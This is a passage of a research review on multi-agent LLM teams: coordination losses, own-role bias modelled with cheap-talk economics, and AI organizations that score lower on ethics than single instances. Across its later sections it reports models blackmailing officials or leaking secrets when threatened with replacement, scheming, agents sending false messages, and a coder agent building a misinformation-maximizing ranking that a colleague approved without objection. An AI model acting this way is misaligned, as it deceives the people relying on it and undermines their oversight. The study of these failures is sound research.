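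The new prompt changed the copies' decision rules but not their information or their goal. Moving the weights from 0.6 to 1/3 reduced the loss in the warehouse example in much the same way. At least part of the tax therefore comes from poor rules. About three-fifths of it remained, and the experiment doesn't show whether better instructions would remove that too.

### Who should speak depends on who knows what

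Park and colleagues also compared five ways of organizing the conversation. In three of them, members spoke in a fixed order, chose the next speaker themselves, or all answered at once without seeing one another's messages. In the other two, a coordinator questioned one member at a time or sent everyone the same question. The researchers found that the best method depended on how the facts were divided among the members.

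In the legal problems, for example, letting each speaker choose the next one scored 3.9 points higher than simultaneous answers when everyone knew one of the facts from the start. It scored 9.8 points lower when the team instead included an extra member with no pivotal fact. So an owner cannot pick a structure by looking at the task alone.

Some of the loss occurs because coordinators send narrow questions. On the finance problems, teams of Qwen3 models that spoke in a fixed order solved 80.5% when each member held one fact, against 62.7% for teams with a coordinator. When one member held all the facts but one, the figures were 67.8% and 36.4%. The coordinator nearly always called on the right members, but its questions covered one topic when the member held facts on several. In one case, the question was about how a company recorded certain fees, and the member's answer left out the facts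 it held about an acquisition, taxes and pay.

Park and colleagues replayed these conversations in the same speaking order but replaced each of the coordinator's questions with "It is your turn to contribute." Success rose from 37.3% to 64.1% when one member held nearly all the information, but only from 65.5% to 71.5% when each held one fact. A narrow question does less harm when the member has only one fact to report. The manager in the consulting firm could make the same mistake by asking the web searcher for the average rent. If the searcher has also read that the only suitable site floods, a literal answer would leave that out.

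Members can also say too much. In a set of tax problems, two members held all the pivotal facts and the others held none. When members answered simultaneously, these teams solved 69.7% of the problems. Park and colleagues then gave the members without pivotal facts case details and the text of tax law as background. Success fell to 22.5%, although the two members with the facts received the same information as before. The others now wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with about 200 from the two with the facts. When Park and colleagues removed the extra messages and had the model decide again, success rose to 68.9%.

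An ideal team would have ignored the extra messages, but the model that made the final decision did not, even though every member was working towards the same correct answer. The experiment does not show whether the extra messages did harm because they were long, distracting or wrong.

Members that see earlier messages can combine facts for the final decision-maker, but they can also repeat and build on earlier errors. In another set of teams, adding correct inferences of this kind to the record raised success by 6 to 18 points, depending on the models. Removing sentences that repeated or built on errors raised success by 1 to 8 points, and half of these gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The inferences helped less when GPT-5.5 made the final decision, presumably because it could combine the facts itself. Simultaneous answers worked best with GPT-5.5 deciding, whereas speaking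 in turn had been better when a Qwen3 model decided.

### Training on the final decision alone

If poor rules cause much of the loss, training should be able to reduce it without anyone specifying how the members should talk. Park and colleagues tried this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward depended only on GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision, not on who spoke or what they said.

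In one experiment, a coordinator questioned members that had to find facts in contracts. Training the coordinator and the members together raised the score on 36 problems from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator learned to ask short questions, averaging 12.5 words, and to question every member on every problem, up from 81% of problems. Training the members first and the coordinator afterwards worked about as well, with a score of 23.3%, but the coordinator's questions grew to 48 words and usually began by copying out the problem. It also questioned every member in only 67% of cases.

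Both methods started from the same model and rewarded the same result, so an unfamiliar communication style does not show whether instances have different goals.

When Park and colleagues moved the jointly trained team to merger agreements, the coordinator still questioned everyone, in all 26 problems, up from 20, but the score barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.6%. The way of asking questions that the team had learned carried over to the new documents, but whatever had improved its decisions about contracts did not.

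Another experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the conversation and made the decision. Training raised the score on company filings from 21.9% to 41.1%, and every member spoke in 87% of problems, up from 62%. The share of pivotal facts that appeared in the conversation rose by 15.9 points. On annual reports, with larger teams than those in training, the score rose from 33.5% to 41.1% and more members spoke, but the share of pivotal facts they mentioned did not clearly increase. Each experiment was a single training run, so other runs might produce different habits.

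### When no member has the deciding fact

Together, the members of every team so far had the facts they needed. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) analyses what happens when they do not. A decision-maker can be certain of choosing a valid action only if at least one action is valid in all the situations that look the same to it. TeamGym's definition of sufficient facts applies this same condition to the best decisions.

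Suppose that *k* situations look identical but each requires a different action. Any method of deciding will choose a given action with the same probability in all of them. The probabilities of the *k* required actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation the chance of being right is at most 1/*k*. Conversation among the members does not help, because they can draw only on what they have already seen.

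Heng tested this with one fixed model, gpt-6-sol, on 40 logs of 60 events each. In each log, three teams change a shared setting, undo changes and restore them, and the model has to name the version now in force. The model solved all 40 when it could see the whole log. Heng then hid the last event, which left three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 right. The model got 12, 17 and 14 right with low, medium and high reasoning effort. A planner and a verifier working together got 13, and so did a majority vote among five attempts, with one task missing because of a technical error. When Heng added one authoritative sentence naming the current version, the model solved all 40.

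The theory predicts this loss, unlike the collaboration tax. Without the missing fact, even an ideal decision-maker could do no better than guess, and rewriting the prompts would help only if it supplied that fact. In a replication with 80 new logs, Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse than guessing, getting at most 6 right when the fact was missing. It nearly always assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing, which was never true in these logs. If the consulting firm's instances have all missed a new planning rule, adding a second reviewer will not reveal it, and some models may confidently assume that the rules are unchanged.

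Heng also studied a case where the facts were available but nobody saw them together. The task was to match terms between the vocabularies of several databases. A chain of matches might run from "author" in one vocabulary through two others and back to "author of paper" in the first, merging two terms that the first vocabulary keeps apart, even though each match looks reasonable. One instance that saw all the matches left no such conflicts in 40 tasks. Separate instances that each handled one pair of vocabularies left conflicts in 9 of the 40. Rechecking each pair found none of these conflicts because they did not exist within any one pair.

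### Roles that the software enforces

In most systems only the prompts keep roles apart, so a team may succeed because one member does another's job. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with the operating system's access controls. The benchmark has 851 task templates and three roles: Planner, Executor and Verifier. No single role can read the full requirements, edit the files and also certify the result.

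Heng reanalysed TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks. Removing the Planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, and removing the Verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. The access controls leave the remaining members without something they need, so these drops don't establish that a team is better than a single agent. It is more useful to compare the team with a single agent that could read and do everything. On the raw scores, the team passed 35.4% of the time and the single agent 15.9%, but many of the single agent's failures were only failures to write the Verifier's sign-off. Without those failures, the pass rates were 36.0% for the team and 31.1% for the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

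Kim and colleagues also found that the value of a team depends on the conditions. Still, it is notable that the single agent scored nearly the same as the team here, given the large losses in the other experiments. These tasks require a lot of file work, and a separate check may have made up for what the team lost by dividing the requirements from the editing. The amount of computation also varied between the arrangements, so we cannot tell from the reanalysis how much the roles themselves contributed.

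In a new experiment on one TeamBench task, Heng allowed the whole team 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five attempts, using between 57 and 72 runs. When Heng showed them a live count, the median number of runs fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. No team exceeded it when the software refused the twenty-first run, or when each role had a fixed share of the 20. Missing information cannot explain why teams that could see the count went over. They may have had no workable rule for sharing the limit, or each role may have cared more about finishing its own part than about staying within the limit. Either would produce the same result.

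## What partly conflicting role goals do to messages and decisions

A role prompt that makes an instance care more about its own part of the work may affect both what the instance tells others and what it does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that any system in which one AI agent delegates work to others should be studied with an agency model.

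### The case for an agency model

The argument combines hidden information with diverging goals. A supervising agent, such as the consulting firm's manager, splits up the job and combines the results. It does not see everything the other instances have read and may not see their reasoning. It also cannot tell from a model's weights why an instance did something. Asking for every document and intermediate step would defeat the purpose of delegating.

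Economists distinguish two problems that hidden information can cause. Moral hazard arises when an agent does something the principal cannot observe, as when an employee slacks off unseen. Adverse selection arises when an agent knows something the principal needed to know beforehand, as when the seller of a used car knows it is defective. Rauba and colleagues apply both to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Scheming is moral hazard when a model misbehaves now and conceals it, and adverse selection when a model behaves well until people trust it and only then pursues its own goal.

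Rauba and colleagues accept that hidden information is harmless if the agents' goals fully match the principal's, so their case depends on the evidence that goals diverge. Much of that evidence comes from simulations in which models learned that they were about to be replaced, or that their goal conflicted with their company's. Some models then blackmailed officials or leaked confidential information to competitors. Rauba and colleagues say the misbehaviour disappeared only when models faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

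Nobody tells the consulting firm's instances that a newer model will replace them, and their prompts don't give them goals that conflict with the firm's. The simulations show that a model can act on a conflicting goal, but not that the words "you are the cost analyst" give it one. A desire to avoid being replaced would also be unlikely to make the analyst and the reviewer disagree, since every instance might have it.

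Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that language models might not maximize utility, since real people do not. They reply that developers explicitly train models to optimize an objective. But all the firm's instances come from the same training, so although this is a reason to expect each instance to pursue something consistently, it doesn't suggest that the analyst and the reviewer will pursue different things.

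*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested a prompt closer to what a firm might write. Adding an instruction to maximize profit shifted eight models' judgments of ambiguous safety signals by 6.8 percentage points over 3,600 trials, even though the instruction also included a warning against failing to report serious risks. However, the instruction states a goal, which a job title does not, and a firm that gave it to every instance would probably shift them all in the same direction.

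### Degrees of own-role bias

An instance might also care about the whole report but somewhat more about its own chapter. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a company with two divisions whose managers have similarly mixed motives. Each manager gives a weight of λ to their own division's profits and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ is between 1/2 and 1. The weight λ is the manager's *own-role bias*. At λ = 1/2 the managers are a team, and at λ = 1 each cares only about their own division. At λ = 0.75, a manager cares three times as much about their own division as about the other.

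The warehouse report has the same structure. The owner's loss is the sum of the losses on the two chapters, where the analyst's chapter loses

(d1 − θ1)² + δ(d1 − d2)²

and the searcher's chapter loses the same with the labels exchanged. Each chapter bears half the cost of any disagreement between them. The analyst minimizes λ times the loss on its own chapter plus 1 − λ times the loss on the searcher's, so its best choice is

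d1 = (λ·θ1 + δ·E[d2]) / (λ + δ).

With δ = 1, an unbiased analyst puts a weight of 1/3 on its own evidence and 2/3 on the size it expects the searcher to recommend. A fully biased analyst (λ = 1) puts a weight of 1/2 on each. It compromises less because it ignores the half of the disagreement cost that falls on the other chapter.

Even complete selfishness does surprisingly little damage by itself. If both selfish instances have all the evidence, they choose d1 = ⅔θ1 + ⅓θ2 and d2 = ⅓θ1 + ⅔θ2, and the owner's expected loss is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an unbiased team. If they exchange no messages, it is 1.50, compared with 1.33. Selfishness therefore adds only 0.09 or 0.17 to the owner's loss, while a lack of communication adds 0.53 even when the team is unbiased.

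### Why a biased instance would exaggerate

These figures assume that messages are either true or absent. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the managers communicate by *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one. Most reports between instances are also cheap talk unless someone checks them. The managers either report to a headquarters, which makes both decisions to minimize total loss, or report to each other and decide separately. In the consulting firm, the manager could act as headquarters and set the sizes in both chapters.

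Suppose the cost evidence supports a building 1,000 square metres larger than planned (θ1 = 1), the demand evidence supports the original plan (θ2 = 0), and the analyst cares only about its own chapter. If the analyst reports truthfully and the manager believes the report, the manager chooses d1 = 0.6 and d2 = 0.4, and the loss on the analyst's chapter is 0.20. If the analyst can make the manager believe that θ1 is 1.5, the manager chooses d1 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.6. The loss on the analyst's chapter then falls to 0.10, but the total loss rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

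The analyst has an even stronger reason to exaggerate to the searcher. If the searcher is also fully biased and both instances tell the truth, they choose sizes of 2/3 and 1/3, and the analyst's chapter loses 0.22. If the analyst instead convinces the searcher that θ1 is 3, the searcher expects a very large recommendation and raises its own choice to 1 to reduce the disagreement. The analyst can then also choose 1, which matches its evidence and leaves its chapter with no loss. The total loss rises from 0.44 to 1, all of it in the searcher's chapter.

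In general, an analyst that does not know θ2 would like headquarters to believe that θ1 is larger than it really is by a proportion of

(2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ),

and would like a peer to believe that it is larger by a proportion of

(2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ).

Both are zero when λ = 1/2, so team members have no reason to exaggerate. At λ = 1 and δ = 1 they are 0.5 and 2, so the analyst wants headquarters to believe θ1 is 1.5 times its true value and a peer to believe it is 3 times its true value. If θ1 is negative, the analyst exaggerates downward.

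When the chapters have to match more closely, a biased analyst is more tempted to exaggerate to headquarters and less tempted to exaggerate to a peer. With δ = 4, a fully biased analyst wants headquarters to believe 1.8 times the truth, up from 1.5, because headquarters now pulls both chapters harder towards a compromise. It wants a peer to believe only 2.25 times the truth, down from 3, because the peer is now more willing to adjust to the analyst's chapter and needs less of a push.

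### What the exaggeration costs

If the manager believes both reports and each is 1.5 times the truth, the owner's expected loss is 1.10. If the instances report to each other and each believes a report that is 3 times the truth, both choose θ1 + θ2. The chapters then agree, but each is off by the full value of the other's evidence. The owner's expected loss is 2.00, the same as if the owner had ignored all the evidence and kept the original plan. The instances are also worse off, with an average loss of 1 per chapter, compared with 0.44 if both had told the truth.

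A manager that knew about the bias would discount the reports. But if it divided every figure by 1.5, the analyst would report 2.25 times the truth, the manager would have to divide by 2.25, and so on. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender can still convey some information by saying only that the value lies in a certain range, provided the ranges are wide enough that no sender gains by naming the wrong one.

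Alonso and colleagues find the same pattern. The ranges are very narrow near zero, where a biased manager has little to exaggerate, and get wider further out. Suppose θ1 and θ2 are each equally likely to take any value between −1.73 and 1.73, a variance of 1. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the two outermost ranges in a report to headquarters run from 0.46 to 1.73 on either side of zero and cover 73% of cases. In a report to a peer, they run from 0.17 to 1.73 and cover 90% of cases, so the searcher usually learns little more than whether the analyst wants a larger or a smaller building.

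The table gives the owner's expected loss with δ = 1. For cheap talk, it uses the most informative equilibrium.

| What the instances do | No bias (λ = 1/2) | Full bias (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Know all the evidence and decide separately | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Report to the manager, which allows for bias and decides | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Report to each other, allow for bias and decide separately | 0.80 | 1.00 |
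| Report to the manager, which believes them and decides | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Exchange no messages | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Report to each other, believe the reports and decide separately | 0.80 | 2.00 |

When the manager decides, all the additional loss comes from the reports, because the manager is unbiased. When fully biased instances decide separately and allow for each other's bias, 0.09 of the additional loss comes from selfish decisions and 0.11 from the information that vague reports leave out.

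The reports matter even more when the bias is small. At λ = 0.6, instances that report to each other and decide separately have an expected loss of 0.839. Only about 0.005 of the additional 0.039 comes from selfish decisions. Because the loss is flat around its minimum, a decision rule close to the best one adds almost nothing to the loss, but even a slight incentive to exaggerate makes reports less precise. An owner who checked only a slightly biased instance's decisions could therefore miss most of the added loss.

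### When the biased managers should still decide

Alonso and colleagues show that when managers are only slightly biased toward their own divisions, the company does better to let them decide separately than to have headquarters decide, however important coordination is. This holds when λ is above 1/2 but no more than 17/28, or about 0.61. At that upper limit, a manager cares about one and a half times as much about its own division as about the other. At λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, the expected loss is 0.839 if the managers decide and 0.843 if headquarters does.

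Headquarters always coordinates the two decisions better, but the managers always adapt them better to local conditions, because each manager knows their own conditions exactly and headquarters has only a vague report. As coordination becomes more important, the managers become more truthful with each other and less truthful with headquarters. This helps the managers keep their advantage when their bias is small.

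Deciding separately is also better for any degree of bias if coordination matters little enough. For managers who care only about their own divisions, this holds for δ below about 0.19. Having headquarters decide is better when both the bias and the need for coordination are large, as in the warehouse example with λ = 1 and δ = 1.

Alonso and colleagues also let one manager decide first, which is how instances often work. The first manager follows its own evidence more closely because it knows the other will have to adjust, which gives the second manager more reason to exaggerate beforehand. For any given bias, headquarters then does better than the managers if coordination is important enough. But for any given need for coordination, the managers still do better if their bias is small enough.

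At λ = 1/2, the two structures perform equally well, and Alonso and colleagues remark that a company able to choose λ would always choose this value. The equal performance depends on their assumption that communication is free and only the managers' motives limit it. In Park and colleagues' experiments, teams of instances with a single goal did better under some structures than others, because the models often failed to pass on or use what they knew. A difference between structures therefore doesn't show bias on its own.

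In companies, own-role bias comes largely from pay and careers. Before 1918, General Motors paid each division manager a share of that division's profits, regardless of what the whole corporation earned, and some managers could gain by acting against the corporation's interests. Instances have no salary or career, so any own-role bias must come from their training or from something in their context, such as a role prompt.

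### How models report when their interests conflict

In Alonso and colleagues' model, managers send vague reports because they expect others to distrust precise ones. Language models seem to behave differently. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver does best by matching the number, but the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount, *b*.

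If *b* is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender that sees exactly 0.26 would like the action to be 0.38, halfway between those two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

The models typically reported the number plus *b*. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Their messages also revealed much more than theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), they averaged 0.82 at the largest *b*, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. (This average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.) Prompts that emphasized honesty and prompts that told the model to maximize its own payoff produced almost the same results.

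A receiver that knows *b* can subtract it and recover the truth, so this kind of exaggeration gains the sender nothing. But if the consulting firm's manager receives a figure of 1.5 and does not know whether the analyst is biased, it cannot tell whether the evidence supports 1.5 or 1.

Some of the models could be vaguer if asked. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning never did. But vagueness would not have helped the sender in this experiment, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the sender's own messages, so it already corrected for the exaggeration. The researchers point out that their results do not show what the models would do if vagueness helped the sender.

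Agents that compete for money also send plainly false messages. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents with separate principals traded in a simulated market over a long period. The experiment was not designed to provoke deception, but a classifier judged 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low or when they had just received one themselves. More capable models were as likely to send them as weaker ones. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested six families of models in a hierarchy. Most models shifted towards making deals when they earned a salary or towards deception when they were anonymous. Even models that were reliably honest under the default rules changed in this way.

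The agents in both studies had something to gain for themselves. The results show how models communicate when their interests conflict, but not whether a reviewer and an analyst working for the same owner have any conflicting interests.

### Changing the goal and keeping the role

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) separated goals from roles by changing one player's goal in a game of Werewolf. Six villagers try to identify and vote out two werewolves, who secretly eliminate a player each night. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone. The researchers told one player to try to win for its team as usual, to care only about its own survival, or to help the other side win. They ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

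The villagers won about 71% of games when everyone had the usual goal. When one villager cared only about surviving, their win rate fell by about 14 percentage points on average, although few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. The selfish player did not survive significantly more often. For every model, the win rate fell most when the selfish player was the Doctor. With Qwen 3.5, the selfish Doctor protected itself 38% of the time, up from 6%. Among players who wanted the other side to win, the Seer did the most damage, lowering the villagers' win rate by up to 57 points, presumably because the others relied on what it told them.

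The players' private reasoning and private actions, such as votes, differed clearly across the three goals, but their public messages looked much the same. The other players voted much as before and mostly failed to identify the player with the altered goal, even when Fauchard and colleagues asked them to look for one.

However, when the Seer cared only about surviving, the share of its statements that revealed its role or whom it had checked fell from 53% to 37%. An analyst with a similar goal might write reports that look normal but omit facts that count against its estimate. Werewolf probably makes such omissions easier than office work does, since players expect deception and already have reasons to conceal their roles.

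### Power without a different goal

A role can also change what an instance is able to do. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four instances of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An instance that takes $3 gains 1 point directly, but everyone, including that instance, loses 0.75 points from the shared remainder. In each round, the instance therefore gains a net 0.25 points by taking $3, while the group as a whole loses 2.

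In the equal version, all four instances act at once. In the others, one instance acts last and sees what the rest have taken. That instance is either a boss, who can take up to $30 like everyone else, or a king, who can take everything left. Across eleven models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds was 35% lower with a boss than with equals, and 73% lower with a king. When the king also announced the size of the pool and could lie about it, the share was 87% lower than with equals.

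The titles do not seem to have caused this. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models and found almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what remained with the original label and 98% with the neutral one, while GPT-4o's took about 30% with either. Every instance had the same kind of self-regarding payoff, but the one that could act last without a limit had more opportunity to pursue it. The firm's reviewer also acts last, so its position might make it behave differently from the analyst even if its prompt gives it no goal of its own.

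Even the agents who were equals were not a team in team theory's sense, because they did not care only about the group's total. If they had, they would have taken nothing and earned 1,440 points together. The best of the six models that Borah reports in most detail averaged 1,052.

The kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models announced a pool smaller than the real one, which makes peasants take less. Borah interprets this as exploiting the peasants because it leaves more for the king, but it also leaves more to grow back for everyone. GPT-4o's king lied in every round, yet three of its five games lasted to the end. A false report is therefore weak evidence of a selfish goal unless one also looks at what the sender does afterwards.

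In Jiang, Hong and colleagues' *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), AI agents played a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer in a simulated supply chain, each trying to minimize its own costs. Orders fluctuated more towards the manufacturer's end of the chain, as they do when people play the same game. When the agents could see one another's stocks and backlogs, the average variance of orders fell from 39 to 20 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31 to 14 for GPT-5. The agents were still minimizing their own costs, so missing information must have caused a good part of the fluctuation. But the simulation supplied the true figures. If the agents had reported their own stocks, they could have distorted them, and sharing information might have helped less.

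### Agents that stop resisting

Opposed goals do not always produce open conflict. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) simulates a financial company's website, where one agent tries to persuade a visitor to contact an adviser. A second agent plays the visitor and is instructed to resist as its persona realistically would. Neither agent is told the other's objective.

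When the persuading agent had only a system prompt, 46% of visitors agreed to contact an adviser and also reported low resistance. Four of the six visitor personas agreed at least 90% of the time, but the other two, a young visitor impatient with delays and a sceptic about fees, agreed only about 1% of the time.

Liss and colleagues also describe conversations during development in which the visitor drifted into agreement without really engaging, but they do not measure how often this happened. When they added a control system that chose the persuading agent's strategy, the success rate rose to 78%. But the system also limited which resistance scores the visitor could report, and a low score was part of the definition of success, so some of the increase may come from these limits rather than better persuasion. If agents told to resist one another can agree so readily, an analyst and a reviewer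 who agree on a draft may still have different goals.

### How one could measure own-role bias

Nobody seems to have measured λ for ordinary job roles. Borah came closest by having two people classify samples of the models' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. GPT-5's reasoning was prosocial 90% of the time as a worker and 80% as a boss, but only 35% as a peasant and 25% as a king. These figures come from about ten samples each. They describe how the model justified its choices and don't measure the weights behind those choices. The roles also differed in power, so the differences in reasoning may not reflect different goals.

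Psychologists have a standard task for measuring how much people care about others, and researchers have already given it to language models. As *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes, the task has six items, each offering nine ways to divide money between oneself and another person. The result is an angle:

arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)).

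If the options lay on a circle, someone who gave a weight of λ to their own money and 1 − λ to the other person's would choose the point whose angle has a tangent of (1 − λ)/λ. An angle of 45° would mean λ = 1/2, and 0° would mean λ = 1. Alonso and colleagues' limit of 17/28 would be about 33°. The real options do not form a circle, so this conversion is only approximate.

One can also estimate directly, from a series of choices, how much weight each agent gives its partner. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) does this for pairs of agents that make 60 decisions together. Assigning a weight in the prompt is less reliable. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), the prompts gave players angles from −15° to 60°, and one explanation offered for the results is that the models stayed more prosocial than their prompts specified.

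To adapt these methods to the consulting firm, one would give an instance a job prompt with no stated goal and have it choose between two versions of the finished report. Suppose version A has 5 errors in the instance's own chapter and 15 in the other, while version B has 10 and 8. If all errors are equally serious, a member of a team chooses B, which has 18 errors in total instead of 20. An instance with λ above 7/12, or about 0.58, chooses A. Repeating the choice many times with different numbers would narrow down λ. The same instance should then make the choices again in the other role, because a model that thinks cost estimates matter more than demand forecasts would favour the cost chapter whichever chapter it had written.

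The sizes that instances recommend could provide a second estimate. If the searcher's figure is fixed at d2 and the analyst knows it, the decision rule gives

λ = δ(d1 − d2) / (θ1 − d1).

With δ = 1, θ1 = 1 and d2 = 0, an unbiased analyst recommends 0.33 and a fully biased one 0.50. A slightly biased analyst, with λ = 0.6, recommends 0.375, so a small arithmetic mistake could look like bias. The prompt would also have to explain what each chapter loses without telling the analyst to minimize the total, because that instruction would assign the goal being measured.

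An instance's choices would be a more reliable measure of whether it favours its own chapter than exaggeration in its reports. Developers train models to be honest, so an instance might report its evidence accurately and still favour its own chapter whenever it has a choice.

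## Telling missing information from differing goals

In *EAIR*, a framework for finding failures in businesses that use AI agents, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who gets credits from several service agents. Each agent stays within its own approval limit, but together the credits exceed the company's cap. An agent that helps break the cap may not know about the earlier credits, may have them in its context without noticing that they matter, or may care more about pleasing the customer than about the cap. Access to the payment history would help only in the first case, and a reminder would help mainly in the second.

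A record of what an agent opened can partly distinguish missing information from differing goals. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, five service roles can look up the policy and the customer's earlier payments, and the software records whether they do. If an agent never opened the payment history, it did not know the total. But an agent under pressure to satisfy customers has a reason not to look, so its ignorance may result from its goal. The simulation can vary this pressure while leaving the history available to every agent.

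A record also doesn't show why an agent failed to use something it had read. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies agents' failures from their logs and separates insufficient context from "context miss", where an agent had the information but didn't use it. An agent could leave the same log whether it overlooked a rule or disregarded it.

### One model alone and the same model in roles

This problem arises most clearly in an experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared one instance of a model with an organization of instances of the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones.

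Ten of the tasks go to an AI consultancy much like the firm with the warehouse client. Managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns such as a web searcher email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. Shen and colleagues based each client's request on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one request, a bank wants to raise its consumer lending profits by 25% and notes that its most profitable customers often come from poorer households.

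A software team handles the other two tasks. A project manager divides each job into tickets, and coders approve one another's work. One program has to recommend 50 news articles that attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5%. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. Shen and colleagues designed both tasks so that no program could fully achieve both the business goal and the ethical goal.

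Several models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics score measures adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave. The software tasks needed no graders because the researchers could run the programs on new data.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better on business goals and worse on ethics than a single instance. In the consultancy tasks, the single instance averaged 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received nearly full marks for ethics and were more common when the model worked alone. Without them, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to increase painkiller sales, for example, the single instance scored 5.16 on ethics and the organization 3.42.

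Human raters also scored the lone instance higher than the organization, with averages of 0.72 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one. The model graders gave the same proposals averages of 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so the human ratings can't show how often two raters would have agreed.

The comparison changes both roles and contexts, so either could produce the gap between the organization's results and the lone instance's. Shen and colleagues gave the lone instance a list of the organization's roles and asked it to simulate their deliberations before writing the proposal, so mentioning a cost analyst is not enough to produce the organization's results. But each instance in the organization holds a single job and sees only its own messages and work, while the lone instance has no single job and can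 see everything it wrote for one role when it writes for the next.

### How the gap depends on the model and the organization

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how much lower the organization's ethics score was than the lone instance's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
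| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | No significant change |

On the news task, the newer model scored about 0.2 higher on ethics both alone and in an organization, so the gap between the two settings remained. In the consultancy, the average gap was small, but a few Opus 4.5 organizations still produced proposals with very low ethics scores on requests about a car plant and an election.

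The consultancy gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 although the jobs and the channels of communication stayed the same, so a division of labour does not make the gap inevitable. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5 had additional alignment training, since Anthropic had tested it specifically for safety as an agent, especially in tasks involving email. Missing information could still have contributed to the gap in the Opus 4.1 organizations, because a better model may tell its colleagues more or ask them better questions.

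Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores when it worked alone, so an organization had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini organizations often failed to send emails in the right format, and the lone instance was better at the business goals. These results provide little evidence about whether roles changed the models' goals.

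Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 members and different hierarchies, mixes of roles and email links. The structure made little difference. If missing information were the main cause of the gap, one might expect more email links to help, although an instance that can email more people may not tell them anything useful.

The share of members told to ignore ethics mattered much more. The most efficient organizations were those that no other organization beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. Each consisted entirely of ordinary instances or entirely of instances told to ignore ethics.

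Team theory can explain why mixed groups do badly. Suppose one member gives up a unit of ethics to gain one unit of profit, while another refuses to give up a unit of ethics for three units of profit. If the first refused its trade and the second accepted, the group would gain two units of profit with no loss of ethics. An efficient group needs every member to make trade-offs at the same rate, as members with a shared objective would. The ordinary organizations that reached the frontier show no sign of such waste. This is weak evidence against the idea that members' roles gave them very different goals, because the frontier depends on which 90 organizations the researchers sampled.

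Shen and colleagues also say that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap, but they report neither the experiments nor any figures. The meaning of this result depends on what the reviewers could read. A reviewer who reads only a ticket cannot notice that it leaves out a constraint. If a reviewer had the client's whole request and still approved a harmful proposal, missing information would be a poor explanation.

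### Constraints that never reached the coder

The software team's transcripts appear to contain clear cases of missing information. In one run of the news task, the project manager gave a coder no instructions about misinformation. The coder, whose job was to write the evaluation script, devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague for approval before implementing it. The colleague had developed a more balanced ranking method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

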